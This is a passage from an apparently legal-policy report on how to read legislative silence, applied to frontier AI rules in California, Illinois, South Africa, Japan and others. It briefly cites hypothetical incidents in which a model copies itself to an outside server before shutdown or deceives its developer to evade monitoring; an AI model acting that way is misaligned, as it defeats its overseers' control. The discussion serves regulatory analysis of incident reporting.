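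In 2005 the court applied this to a police law in Lower Saxony. The law let police monitor telephone calls to gather evidence for prosecuting crimes that people might commit in the future. Federal criminal procedure already set out in detail when investigators could monitor calls, and it did not go that far. The judges concluded that the federal parliament had consciously chosen not to extend surveillance further. They reasoned that the federal limits would be pointless if each state could authorise similar surveillance on looser terms, and they saw no sign that parliament was willing to accept parallel state rules. They declared the provision void, partly for this reason and partly because it violated the privacy of telecommunications.

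### Silence between states

International law has no parliament, so courts look for unwritten rules in what governments do and in whether they act from a sense of legal duty. Governments usually do nothing, and their inaction is hard to interpret.

In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that states other than a ship's own rarely brought such prosecutions, and argued that this showed a customary rule against them. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, rejected this argument on its president's casting vote. The court reasoned that the rarity of prosecutions showed at most that states had often abstained, and that abstention could prove a custom only if states had abstained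 because they felt obliged to.

On this reasoning, if forty countries have never banned releasing the weights of frontier models, that doesn't show they accept a duty to permit it. Some may never have considered the issue, and others may be content to leave it alone for now.

In 2018 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, addressed a different kind of silence, that of states that do not react while others follow a practice. Under its Conclusion 10(3) on customary law, a state's failure to react over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided that it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. According to the Commission's commentary, a state was in a position to react only if it knew of the practice, or should have known because the practice was so public, and had enough time and ability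 to respond. Circumstances call for a reaction when, for example, the practice harms the state's interests or rights.

American labour law has a counterpart to the requirement that circumstances call for a reaction. In the Supreme Court case *Shore Line v. Transportation Union*, a railroad claimed it could move its crews' reporting points during a dispute because its agreement with the union did not forbid it. Justice Black answered that parties often leave out conditions that satisfy both sides. Similarly, a government satisfied with developers' voluntary testing has little reason to write a rule, so its silence may reflect that satisfaction rather than a view that testing should be optional.

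### Four shared conditions

Each court lists different requirements, but four conditions recur across these systems, and a researcher can look for evidence of each.

- Awareness. The people with power over the rule knew about the specific question. Hearings, consultation papers and briefing notes are good evidence, and a figure in an appendix is not. *Zuber* failed on this condition.
- Opportunity. They had a real chance to act, in the form of a bill, a rulemaking or a scheduled review, and enough time to use it. The tax code that Congress kept amending after 1970 gave it plenty of chances.
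- Capacity. They had the legal authority, staff and knowledge to act. The Federal Power Commission believed that it lacked authority over rural cooperatives, and the International Law Commission would excuse a state that was unable to respond.
- A record of the alternative rejected. There is a document showing that the rule was on the table and that someone with authority turned it down, ideally with a reason. Examples are a deleted clause, a vote, or a published decision to take no action.

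The condition that fails suggests which kind of silence it is. If officials were unaware of the question, the silence is probably an unaddressed gap. If they knew about it but never had a chance to decide, it is usually a lapse. If they lacked the staff to handle it, it may be a deferral or a lapse. If the first three conditions hold but no record survives, the silence could still be a refusal, but nobody can show it. Even when all four hold, the kind of silence depends on the reasons in the record. For example, if members rejected a bill because they thought the cybersecurity act already covered the subject, the silence is reliance on that act.

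### One question under every test

Ardane is an invented federation whose parliament passed a Frontier Models Act in 2025. Developers must report any incident that kills or seriously injures someone. The act does not mention near misses, such as a model that copies itself to an outside server before staff shut it down. The first draft required developers to report these too. After two days of hearings, a committee removed the clause by 12 votes to 8, and parliament passed the rest. Two later bills to restore it died in committee.

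The act also lets the federal AI agency add to the list of reportable events. The agency assigned nine specialists to spend a year studying whether to add near misses. It decided not to, because too few were on record for it to write a workable definition. The province of Keld then passed its own law requiring developers to report near misses within a week.

All four conditions hold here. Parliament and the agency knew about near misses, had the chance and the means to require reports, and left a record of choosing not to. If an insurer asked a court to read near misses into the federal act so that it could use the reports to set premiums, it should lose under each of the doctrines. In Switzerland or Germany, the deleted clause would make the omission a qualified silence. An American court could reason, as in *Zuber*, that drafters who listed reportable events would have included near misses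 if they had wanted them reported. The two failed bills hardly affect this analysis.

A developer's challenge to Keld's law is harder to predict. Under the approach in *Sprietsma*, the provinces can still require near-miss reports, because the agency refused to do so for lack of evidence, not as a policy that nobody should require them. Had the agency concluded that the reports would overwhelm every regulator with useless information and that developers should be free of them throughout Ardane, its refusal would resemble the absence of a tanker ban in *Ray*, and the challenge would probably succeed.

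A German court would look mainly at what parliament did. The act sets out in detail which incidents developers must report, and parliament knowingly left out near misses. If every province could require developers to report them anyway, the limit might have little point. The Keld law would therefore be at risk of being struck down, even though the agency never objected to it.

But suppose the committee's minutes show that four of the twelve members who voted to delete the clause did so because they expected the provinces to deal with near misses. Then only eight of the twenty members wanted no near-miss reporting anywhere. This is an example of the sceptics' objection about collective intention, and it would make it much harder to say that parliament meant to stop the provinces from requiring such reports. The deletion proves only that the committee rejected a federal duty.

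### Where the doctrines conflict

The cases disagree most clearly about failed bills. *Zuber* gives silence less weight when it follows failed attempts to amend the law, while *Bob Jones* treats thirteen such attempts as evidence of acquiescence. The two can mostly be reconciled, because Congress had held hearings and legislated on closely related questions in *Bob Jones* but not in *Zuber*. Lawyers who quote either case without those facts can support almost any position.

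American and German courts also start from different presumptions. American courts generally assume that states keep their traditional powers over health and safety unless Congress clearly meant to displace them, so an ambiguous federal silence tends to favour the state. Germany's Article 72 also lets states act until the federation does, but once a detailed federal law exists, German judges seem readier to find that its omissions were meant to bind the states.

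A Swiss judge who finds a genuine gap in the law has to supply a rule. Under the *Lotus* judgment, by contrast, courts cannot presume restrictions on a state's freedom, so a state may generally do what no rule of international law forbids. A frontier AI question that nobody has considered could therefore require a Swiss judge to make law but leave governments free to act under international law.

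## What can a search of a country's laws establish about what is missing?

Judges who interpret a statute's silence usually have the text in front of them and lawyers on both sides looking for anything useful. A researcher who wants to know which of twenty countries make developers report serious incidents must first find out whether each country has such a rule, and may miss one that exists. Schwab and colleagues documented how they decided that a rule was missing, so readers can judge how much weight to give those findings.

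### How the researchers searched

The sample is the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, ranging from Kenya to Japan. None is home to a company that trains frontier models, which leaves out the United States and China. Five researchers divided the jurisdictions among themselves and looked for provisions in four areas:

- duties to assess the large-scale risks of general-purpose AI
- duties to test models or verify claims about them
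- prohibitions on uses or capabilities, and duties to watch for serious incidents
- duties to report serious incidents

The researchers used two existing inventories, the OECD's AI Policy Navigator and UNESCO's country profiles, for orientation. They then searched official gazettes, statute databases, decrees, and the websites of every ministry and regulator responsible for AI. They did not accept news reports or law-firm summaries as sources. They used the same search terms for every country, including words for general-purpose AI as well as "audit", "prohibition" and "serious incident". They searched the full list even where they expected to find nothing, which guards against giving up early on a country not known for regulating AI.

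A search counted as complete once the researcher had checked every type of source and an outside expert had reviewed the findings without naming another instrument. The team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan and got written reviews for the other seventeen countries. If a completed search found nothing in an area, the researcher recorded a confirmed absence. If the researcher could not finish the search or was not satisfied with it, the entry was marked "coverage uncertain" and needed further research or a second researcher.

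The search closed on 30 July 2026 with 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. From these, the team extracted 382 positive provisions, about 22 percent of them binding, and recorded 205 confirmed absences. Together these make up all 587 records in the dataset, so the team must have resolved every uncertain case or left it out.

### What counted as a rule

To enter the dataset, an instrument had to define general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or contain a working provision in one of the four areas that responds to risks specific to such models. Loss of control over a system and significant help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons automatically counted as such risks. Apart from national strategies and similar papers, an instrument also had to direct somebody to do something.

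The search excluded defence and national security, where many documents are secret and nobody can tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. It also left out court judgments, most voluntary company commitments, regulators' preliminary proposals and anything that had expired or been withdrawn.

Because of these choices, a confirmed absence means only that the researchers found no rule directed at general-purpose AI. Suppose a country's cybersecurity act requires every software company to report any failure that endangers life, and never mentions AI. An AI developer there would have to report a fatal incident, but the act would not enter the dataset, and the country could be recorded as a confirmed absence.

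Near misses are missing from the data for a different reason. Schwab and colleagues used the OECD's threshold for a serious incident, which requires actual harm, such as a death or serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a jurisdiction with no duty to report near misses from one whose duty fell outside this definition. Their blank entries therefore cannot show whether other jurisdictions share the gap in Illinois's law.

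### How much an empty result proves

Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that a rule exists, and s the probability that a search finds it if it does. A search finds nothing if there is no rule, which has probability 1 − p, or if there is one and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − s). These add up to 1 − ps, so the probability that there is no rule, given that the search found none, is (1 − p)/(1 − ps).

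If 30 of 100 countries have the rule, a search that finds it in 90 percent of those 30 will miss three. The search will find no rule in 73 countries, and 70 of them (96 percent) will have none. A search that finds the rule in only half of the 30 will miss 15. It will find no rule in 85 countries, and 70 of them (82 percent) will have none.

| Chance that a rule exists (p) | Search finds 50% of rules | Search finds 70% | Search finds 90% |
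|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The bottom row applies to countries whose neighbours nearly all have the rule. Even if a very good search finds nothing in such a country, there is still a 29 percent chance that a rule exists, so it makes sense to search again.

The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of absences a study reports. If a study reports twenty absences and each is 96 percent certain, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 44 percent, assuming the errors are independent. At least one is therefore probably wrong, though nobody knows which.

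Researchers can estimate s by having two people search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 rules, the second finds 16, and 12 are on both lists. The second found 12 of the first's 20, which suggests a success rate of 60 percent, and the first found 12 of the second's 16, which suggests 75 percent. Together they would miss 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent, of the rules, so their combined s is about 0.9. This works only if the two don't miss rules for the same reasons. Two people who read only English, for example, will both miss a Korean decree and overestimate s.

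Schwab and colleagues assigned one researcher to each jurisdiction, so there are no overlapping lists to compare. The outside expert partly makes up for this, since someone who knows the field might well notice a missing law, though probably not a missing clause.

Two features of the study would lower s somewhat. For 471 of the 587 records, a language model located candidate provisions in the texts, and a researcher then checked each one against the source. This check can catch a provision the model misread, but not one it missed. The team also lacked proficiency in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean and relied on AI-assisted translation for documents in those languages. The blanks for Germany and Israel are therefore probably a little less certain than Canada's.

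### 205 absences in 80 cells

The paper counts 205 confirmed absences, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 cells, so the absences can't correspond one-to-one to empty cells. The study's summary table has only twenty empty cells for those jurisdictions: ten for incident reporting, five for risk assessment, three for evaluation and two for prohibitions. The paper counts 78 confirmed absences for incident reporting alone.

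The method section describes an absence as a finding about a jurisdiction and an area, but the appendices suggest that most absences most likely mean "this instrument has nothing on this area". This is an inference, since Schwab and colleagues don't say so outright. By default, one record covers one section of one instrument, and researchers can enter "confirmed absent" on such a record. The step of the scope test that determines where absences go was also run on every instrument in the dataset.

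The numbers fit this inference well. If 78 of the 101 instruments have nothing on incident reporting, the other 23 have something. The paper counts 27 reporting provisions, and it appears to place two in the EU's AI Act, three in a Brazilian bill and two in a Japanese procurement guideline. If the other twenty each come from a separate instrument, that makes 23 instruments. The published catalogue lists the areas each instrument addresses, so anybody could test the inference by counting the gaps. The provision records are available only on request.

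If the inference is right, the total is a poor measure of how many countries lack a reporting rule. The United Kingdom has sixteen instruments and two reporting provisions, so it would account for at least fourteen of the 78 absences. Switzerland has one instrument and no reporting provision, so it would account for one. A government that published ten more AI strategies without mentioning incidents would add ten absences, even though its law had not changed. A better measure is the share of jurisdictions with no reporting provision of their own, which is ten out of twenty, not the three-quarters suggested by comparing 78 absences with 27 provisions. Two of those ten, France and Germany, are covered by EU law.

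Even the count of twenty empty cells is slightly uncertain. The summary table shows a provision on evaluation for Taiwan, but the text lists Taiwan among four jurisdictions that have none.

### Why South Africa's row is empty

South Africa is the only one of the twenty with nothing in any area. The researchers searched its statutes, regulatory guidance and strategies, had an expert check the result, and found only one candidate, a draft national AI policy that the government had withdrawn in April 2026. Someone who saw only the empty row and the word "withdrawn" might guess that South Africa had considered regulating AI and decided against it.

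The government withdrew the draft because it cited several academic journals that did not exist. Cabinet had approved it for public comment, and the official gazette published it on 10 April. It proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority, according to CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. The news outlet News24 then discovered the false citations, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. Malatsi said the most likely explanation was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had properly verified them, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency.

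Nobody in government said the rules themselves were a mistake. When Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, a minister said it would "allow a rework" of the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the formal notice, dated 12 June, withdrew the draft "in its entirety". The researchers had begun their search four days earlier. If officials had checked the draft's references, South Africa's row might not be empty.

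This is a deferral, because the government considered a policy, put it off and set dates for returning to it. The drafting team had until 30 November to give the minister a new version, which is due to reach Cabinet by March 2027. *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the public will not see it until Cabinet approves it for comment. This timetable is months later than the government had promised, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026).

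The process was already slow before the false references. The department published a discussion document in April 2024 and then a policy framework. Mzekandaba (2025), in *Malatsi vows to finalise SA's AI policy*, found no reported progress since the framework went out for consultation. Malatsi denied deliberately delaying the policy and blamed the many layers of consultation. If the March date is missed too, the absence of rules will start to look like a lapse.

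Parliament is also still considering the subject. Officials were due to brief its communications committee on 17 November, but the one who attended had no mandate to lead the delegation. iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* also reports that, at the same meeting, the committee's researcher proposed an AI Act that would ban some practices and provide for independent audits. Members welcomed the research but worried about overlapping regulators and the effect on innovation. The committee has not adopted the proposal.

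All of this evidence concerns whether South Africa should have an AI policy, not whether developers must report serious incidents, which the ministers did not mention when they explained the withdrawal. If the withdrawn draft contained a reporting duty, South Africa has deferred that duty along with the policy. Otherwise, the duty may be a gap that the deferred policy did not address. Checking this would require the April gazette, which the study's scope rules exclude.

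A country with an empty row may still have laws that apply to AI. iAfrica's *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* points out that the country's data protection act already restricts some decisions about people based solely on automated profiling.

### Lists of laws and lists of questions

Most trackers of AI policy start from documents. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes the OECD's tracker as a comprehensive inventory of national strategies, policies and laws. Schwab and colleagues count 89 state profiles in the OECD's navigator and observe that such inventories often give an instrument's status without listing the duties it imposes or who bears them. These inventories help readers find existing documents, but they don't record which ones are missing. If Merrin's profile contained one digital strategy and nothing about incidents, a reader could not tell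 whether anybody had looked for an incident-reporting duty.

Some jurisdictions appear to have no rules only because a survey left them out. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Stanford AI Index counts only AI-related bills passed in G20 states, so it covers eleven of their twenty jurisdictions. Chile is not in the G20, so its absence from that count does not show whether its legislature has passed any. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* covers five early movers and leaves out any jurisdiction with only non-binding principles. That is reasonable for a study of binding rules, but it would mislead anyone who used the study to find out which jurisdictions have said nothing about AI.

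Software that answers questions from a collection of laws has the same problem, and it reports what is missing from the collection in full sentences. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) describes a system of this kind built on 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions, 45 of which have just one document each. The paper attributes this to which documents are available and to differences in regulatory approach, and says it does not measure how active regulators are. When the researchers asked the system to compare the national AI strategies of Egypt and India, it answered that its sources held no specific information about India's. India has had a national AI strategy since 2018. The answer was accurate about the sources, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that India had no strategy.

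When the system finds no national rules for an EU member state, it brings in EU rules, which avoids some false blanks. This helps a company asking which rules apply in France, but not a researcher asking what France itself has decided.

Trackers can avoid the ambiguity by starting from a fixed list of questions. The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker used the same questions for every country, such as whether the government had closed schools. Coders entered 0 for "no measures" and a higher number for a recommendation or an order to close, and they left the cell blank if there was no data. A zero therefore meant that somebody had looked and found no measure, not that data was missing.

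Françoise Baylis and colleagues made a further distinction in their 2020 survey of genome-editing policy by recording explicit permission separately from prohibition. They examined 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Of those 96, 75 prohibited using a genetically modified embryo to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly permitted it. Twenty-three countries prohibited laboratory research with such embryos, 11 explicitly permitted it, and most had no policy that specifically addressed it. A country that permits something in writing has plainly made a decision, but a table that listed only prohibitions would show the same blank for it as for a country that had never discussed embryos.

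*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions under a protocol that records how the researchers searched, which evidence was missing and when they stopped. Schwab and colleagues also code the absences, but they still organise their records around documents, which probably explains why they counted twenty empty cells as 205 absences.

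### One code for two countries

Even a thorough search of a country's laws can't establish why a rule is missing. It would confirm the absence of incident reporting rules both in Norland, which voted them down, and in Merrin, which never took them up.

The scope rules make this worse. Norland's failed bill would not count as a current instrument. The researchers used records of legislative debates only to corroborate other findings, and they left out regulators' preliminary proposals. Such material would clutter a dataset of rules, but it is where a government's reasons for having no rule are most likely to appear.

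Schwab and colleagues mostly keep to what their method can support, but one of their inferences goes beyond it. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or of a type of it, yet most of the instruments that impose duties don't use one. They infer that this gap reflects a decision rather than ignorance of the concept. The definitions show awareness, at least in whichever ministry or agency wrote them. But a definition in an agency's guidance is weak evidence that a legislature considered using it in a statute, had the time and staff to do so, and decided not to.

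When the study explains why a rule is missing, the explanation usually comes from a reviewer or interviewee. An expert reviewer attributed Switzerland's nearly empty row to reliance on the EU's AI Act, which also applies to some companies outside the EU. An interviewee said Canada prefers sector-by-sector rules because its government prioritises commercialising AI. Occasionally the reason is in a document. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents with no threat of penalty, so the missing penalty there is deliberate.

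To find out why a rule is missing, a researcher has to run another search, through failed bills, consultation responses, committee minutes and questions to ministers. The same arithmetic applies to this search. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that lawmakers considered incident reporting, and a 50 percent chance that a search would find the evidence if they did, since much of it is in internal files. If the search finds nothing, the chance that they never considered it is 82 percent. A researcher could be 96 percent sure that Merrin has no rule and still have roughly a one in five chance of being wrong to call the missing rule an unaddressed gap.

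## Where have lawmakers considered frontier AI rules and refused them?

California is the easiest place to run that second search, because committee staff publish an analysis of each bill before its hearing. Their analyses of SB 53 also discuss an earlier bill, SB 1047. They record which frontier AI duties legislators drafted, weakened and deleted in 2024 and 2025, and occasionally why.

### The veto of SB 1047

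State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was more demanding than any frontier AI law that an American state has enacted since. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have needed a safety protocol before training a model, including cybersecurity measures and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30 percent for repeat offences. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers would have had 72 hours to report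 a safety incident.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 despite resistance from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

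None of this is an objection to a particular duty. Newsom did not mention audits, shutdown or incident reports, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". A California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but must accept or reject the rest whole, so the veto is weak evidence of what Newsom thought of any single part.

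For frontier rules in general, the veto of SB 1047 worked more like a deferral. Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to propose a policy framework. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, as SB 1047 would have, so the veto did not permanently rule out incident reporting in California.

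### How the shutdown duty disappeared

SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to turn off the models they directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee put a weaker version into SB 53, under which developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model during a critical incident. The committee noted in its analysis that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require them to have that ability. This is good evidence of a refusal, because the members could compare the two rules and chose the weaker one.

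By September, the committee's summary of the bill no longer included the disclosure requirement either. Its list of major changes does not mention the deletion, though "simplifying disclosure requirements" may cover it. California's legislative record therefore clearly shows that lawmakers refused the shutdown duty, but contains almost nothing about why they dropped the disclosure requirement.

CSIS calls the shutdown requirement one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions and notes that none of the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan include it. Drafters in the other three states may have learned from the fight in California, or they may have started from texts that no longer contained the requirement.

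The EU has no shutdown duty for frontier models either, but for a different reason. According to CSIS, legislators negotiating the AI Act never considered one, not even the members of the European Parliament who wanted the strictest rules. National governments were reluctant to put any obligations on frontier developers, so supporters of a shutdown duty may have kept quiet because they expected to lose. That would be a case of anticipated reactions, but nobody seems to have documented it.

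### How SB 53 lost its audits

The same committee added an audit clause to SB 53 on 16 July 2025. The clause would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety protocol. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said the requirement would start only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that technology companies objected and that no committee member voted against the bill.

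The clause was still in the bill on 26 August, when Stanford Law School (2025) listed it in an analysis. Legislators had removed it by 5 September. The committee's next analysis listed the deletion first among the changes they had made "to address opposition concerns". The analysis also noted that the clause had matched the emphasis Newsom's experts placed on independent evaluation.

Nobody has publicly said who asked for the deletion. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all discussed the amendments. Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details. When the paper asked his staff why the changes were made and who had worked on individual edits, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". Some of the work happened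 in the Appropriations Committee, which decides on bills in secret and was considering about 260 others at the time.

Even so, all four conditions that courts look for hold here. Legislators knew about audits, had two months to decide on them, and could have kept a clause they had already drafted, and the published analysis records the deletion. California therefore refused compulsory audits. The record shows no separate vote on the clause, however. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the Assembly passed the final bill as a whole by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Some of those members probably still wanted audits and thought a bill without them was better than another veto.

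California has since acted on AI audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will approve independent organisations to assess AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary. Legislators also passed a bill to create a registry of AI auditors. The bill was by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that added the audit clause in 2025. California still has no rule requiring the use of these auditors.

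### New York, Illinois and the same template

New York's record is less detailed. CSIS doesn't say who removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act or why. As in California, developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators but don't have to use them. Legislators also dropped the act's whistleblower protections.

Illinois's act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the Californian and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Illinois legislators added the annual independent audit that the other two states had removed, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028, two years earlier than California's would have.

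The Illinois act shows that an audit duty fits into the kind of law the other two states passed, so drafting problems can't explain its absence there. The shortage of auditors also looks like a reason to delay the duty, since Illinois expects to have enough of them by 2028. But Illinois acted in 2026, about nine months after California, when two states had already passed laws and companies had got used to the idea, so an audit clause might still have caused SB 53 to fail in 2025.

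### The missing near misses

The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed during SB 53's last weeks. The July version counted any theft or unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, but the September version counted these only if they led to death or injury. Loss of control that damaged property but caused no death or injury also stopped counting. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counted in every case in July, but by September it counted only if the model did so in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

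The committee's September analysis describes this as limiting certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". California has therefore refused to require reports of some near misses, and comparing the two versions of the text shows which ones. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen weights matter before anyone is hurt because a thief who fully controls a model can train its safeguards away. The committee recorded no opposing argument. Business groups complained at the time that developers might not know all the facts within the 15-day deadline. That difficulty applies to near misses too, but the groups raised it about reporting in general.

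The Illinois act leaves out the same near misses, but its drafters took over a list that Californians had already cut. Leaving an item off a list is normally decent evidence of a choice, but the Illinois drafters may have agreed with the cuts or may never have compared the July and September versions. Without some sign that they discussed the near misses, the omission is better evidence of what California decided than of what Illinois decided.

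### Four governments without a general AI law

In 2025, the governments of Australia, India, Japan and Switzerland each considered a general AI law and announced that they didn't need one for now, though their positions differed somewhat.

Australia had gone furthest towards binding rules. In September 2024 its industry department proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for general-purpose models and for AI in high-risk settings, including testing before release and monitoring afterwards. One legal option was a stand-alone AI act. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government did not take the guardrails forward. It decided to rely on existing laws, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses, and to set up an AI Safety Institute to look for gaps in them. This report classifies that decision as reliance on older law, though the government could return to the question if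 the institute finds a gap. At the end of July 2026 Schwab and colleagues counted thirteen Australian instruments on general-purpose AI, ten of them soft law, and found that the new institute had no enforcement powers.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 similarly concluded that existing laws could handle many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. They recommended reviewing those laws and amending them where they fell short. By July 2026, India had five provisions on incident reporting, more than any other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample except the EU. These provisions apply to public authorities, suppliers, online intermediaries and companies that deploy AI, but none applies to model developers.

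India's narrower decision to attach no penalty to its proposed incident database is easier to document. An advisory committee on AI in finance also recommended leniency towards firms that report in good faith, to encourage prompt reporting. Of the 27 reporting provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, only the two Indian ones deliberately rule out a penalty. Another nineteen specify no consequence for failing to report, which could be a choice, an oversight or a result of the instrument having no legal force. India's reasoning is sensible, because fear of punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes. But without a penalty, companies may not report the incidents that embarrass them most, and India will find it hard to tell how often that happens.

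Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It commits the government to a national AI plan, asks companies to cooperate, and allows officials to investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it has no fines. In early 2024, a project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party had drafted a stricter law with binding duties for developers of the largest models, including reports to the government. A government expert panel later recommended relying on existing laws and companies' own efforts, with new regulation only where those were not enough. In July 2026, Japan still had no binding law aimed at general-purpose AI, although companies tend to treat ministry guidance as an order.

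On 12 February 2025, Switzerland's Federal Council, the national government, announced that it would ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. It had also considered carrying on with rules for each sector, or ratifying the convention and adopting rules like those in the EU's AI Act as well. Under the chosen option, changes to the law would be specific to each sector wherever possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Switzerland has therefore refused an equivalent of the AI Act but only deferred legislation on the convention, which the ministries were to draft for public consultation by the end of 2026.

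Schwab and colleagues' reviewer saw reliance on the EU's AI Act as a reason for Switzerland's thin rules. That reliance makes sense for frontier models, because a developer that wants European customers has to follow the EU rules anyway, and Swiss users get the same model. It works less well for incident reports, which developers send to the AI Office in Brussels. Switzerland is not in the EU, so a Swiss regulator could learn about an accident in Zurich later than an official in Brussels.

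### Does refusing an AI act mean refusing a frontier rule?

A general AI act and a frontier AI rule apply to very different groups. Suppose a cabinet rejects an AI act because 9,000 hospitals, banks and employers would have to document every piece of software they use to make decisions about people. A duty to report frontier AI incidents would create no work for them. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies covered by SB 53, California's frontier AI law. A cabinet that rejected the act because of the paperwork has given no reason against the narrower duty, and may never have considered it.

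A refusal more clearly extends to a frontier rule when the rejected text contained one and the reason for rejecting the text also applies to that rule. Australia's proposed guardrails would have covered general-purpose models, so the government did consider a frontier rule. But the proposed duties were about testing and managing risk, and dropping them doesn't settle whether Australia would require developers to report accidents. The party draft in Japan was aimed at the largest models and included reports to the government. The panel's reason for relying on voluntary efforts applies to big companies as much as small ones, so Japan's choice looks most like a refusal of frontier duties. The Swiss option modelled on the AI Act included rules for general-purpose models, but they were a small part of a large package. India's committee considered incident reporting and preferred a database without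 penalties to a binding duty.

California shows that rejecting a package of frontier AI rules does not necessarily mean rejecting each rule in it. Governor Newsom vetoed one set of frontier duties and signed a smaller set a year later. The smaller set included incident reporting, so the state's refusal of that duty, if it was one, lasted twelve months. It did not include a shutdown duty, which the state has now refused for more than two years.

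Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that rejecting a general act never amounts to refusing frontier rules. Some governments reject a general act because they oppose any binding rule on AI developers until there is proof of serious harm. They would reject a narrow frontier duty for the same reason, even if nobody has proposed one, so their refusal does extend to frontier AI. A researcher can tell this only by knowing why the government rejected the act.

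### Is the stated reason the real one?

So it matters whether the reasons governments give are the ones they acted on. Officials have an incentive to give a reason that sounds better than the real one, or to pick the least controversial of several.

Newsom's reasons for the veto can be checked against his decision on a similar later bill, SB 53. In his veto message, he objected to rules that covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties only on developers with revenues above $500 million. Newsom signed it even though business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, pointed out that it would miss small developers of risky models and quoted his own experts in support.

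Suppose, for illustration, that a reader of Newsom's veto message thought it equally likely that the deciding issue was the bill's narrow scope or its burden on companies. The reader might put the chance that he would sign SB 53 at 30 percent if the issue was scope, and at 90 percent if it was burden, because SB 53 had dropped the heaviest duties. After he signed, the reader should put the probability that burden was the deciding issue at 75 percent. However, Newsom could have cared about scope in 2024 and cared less in 2025, because a law that mostly requires companies to publish their plans may give the public less false security than one that bans unsafe releases. SB 53 also partly addresses the complaint about adaptability by requiring a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027.

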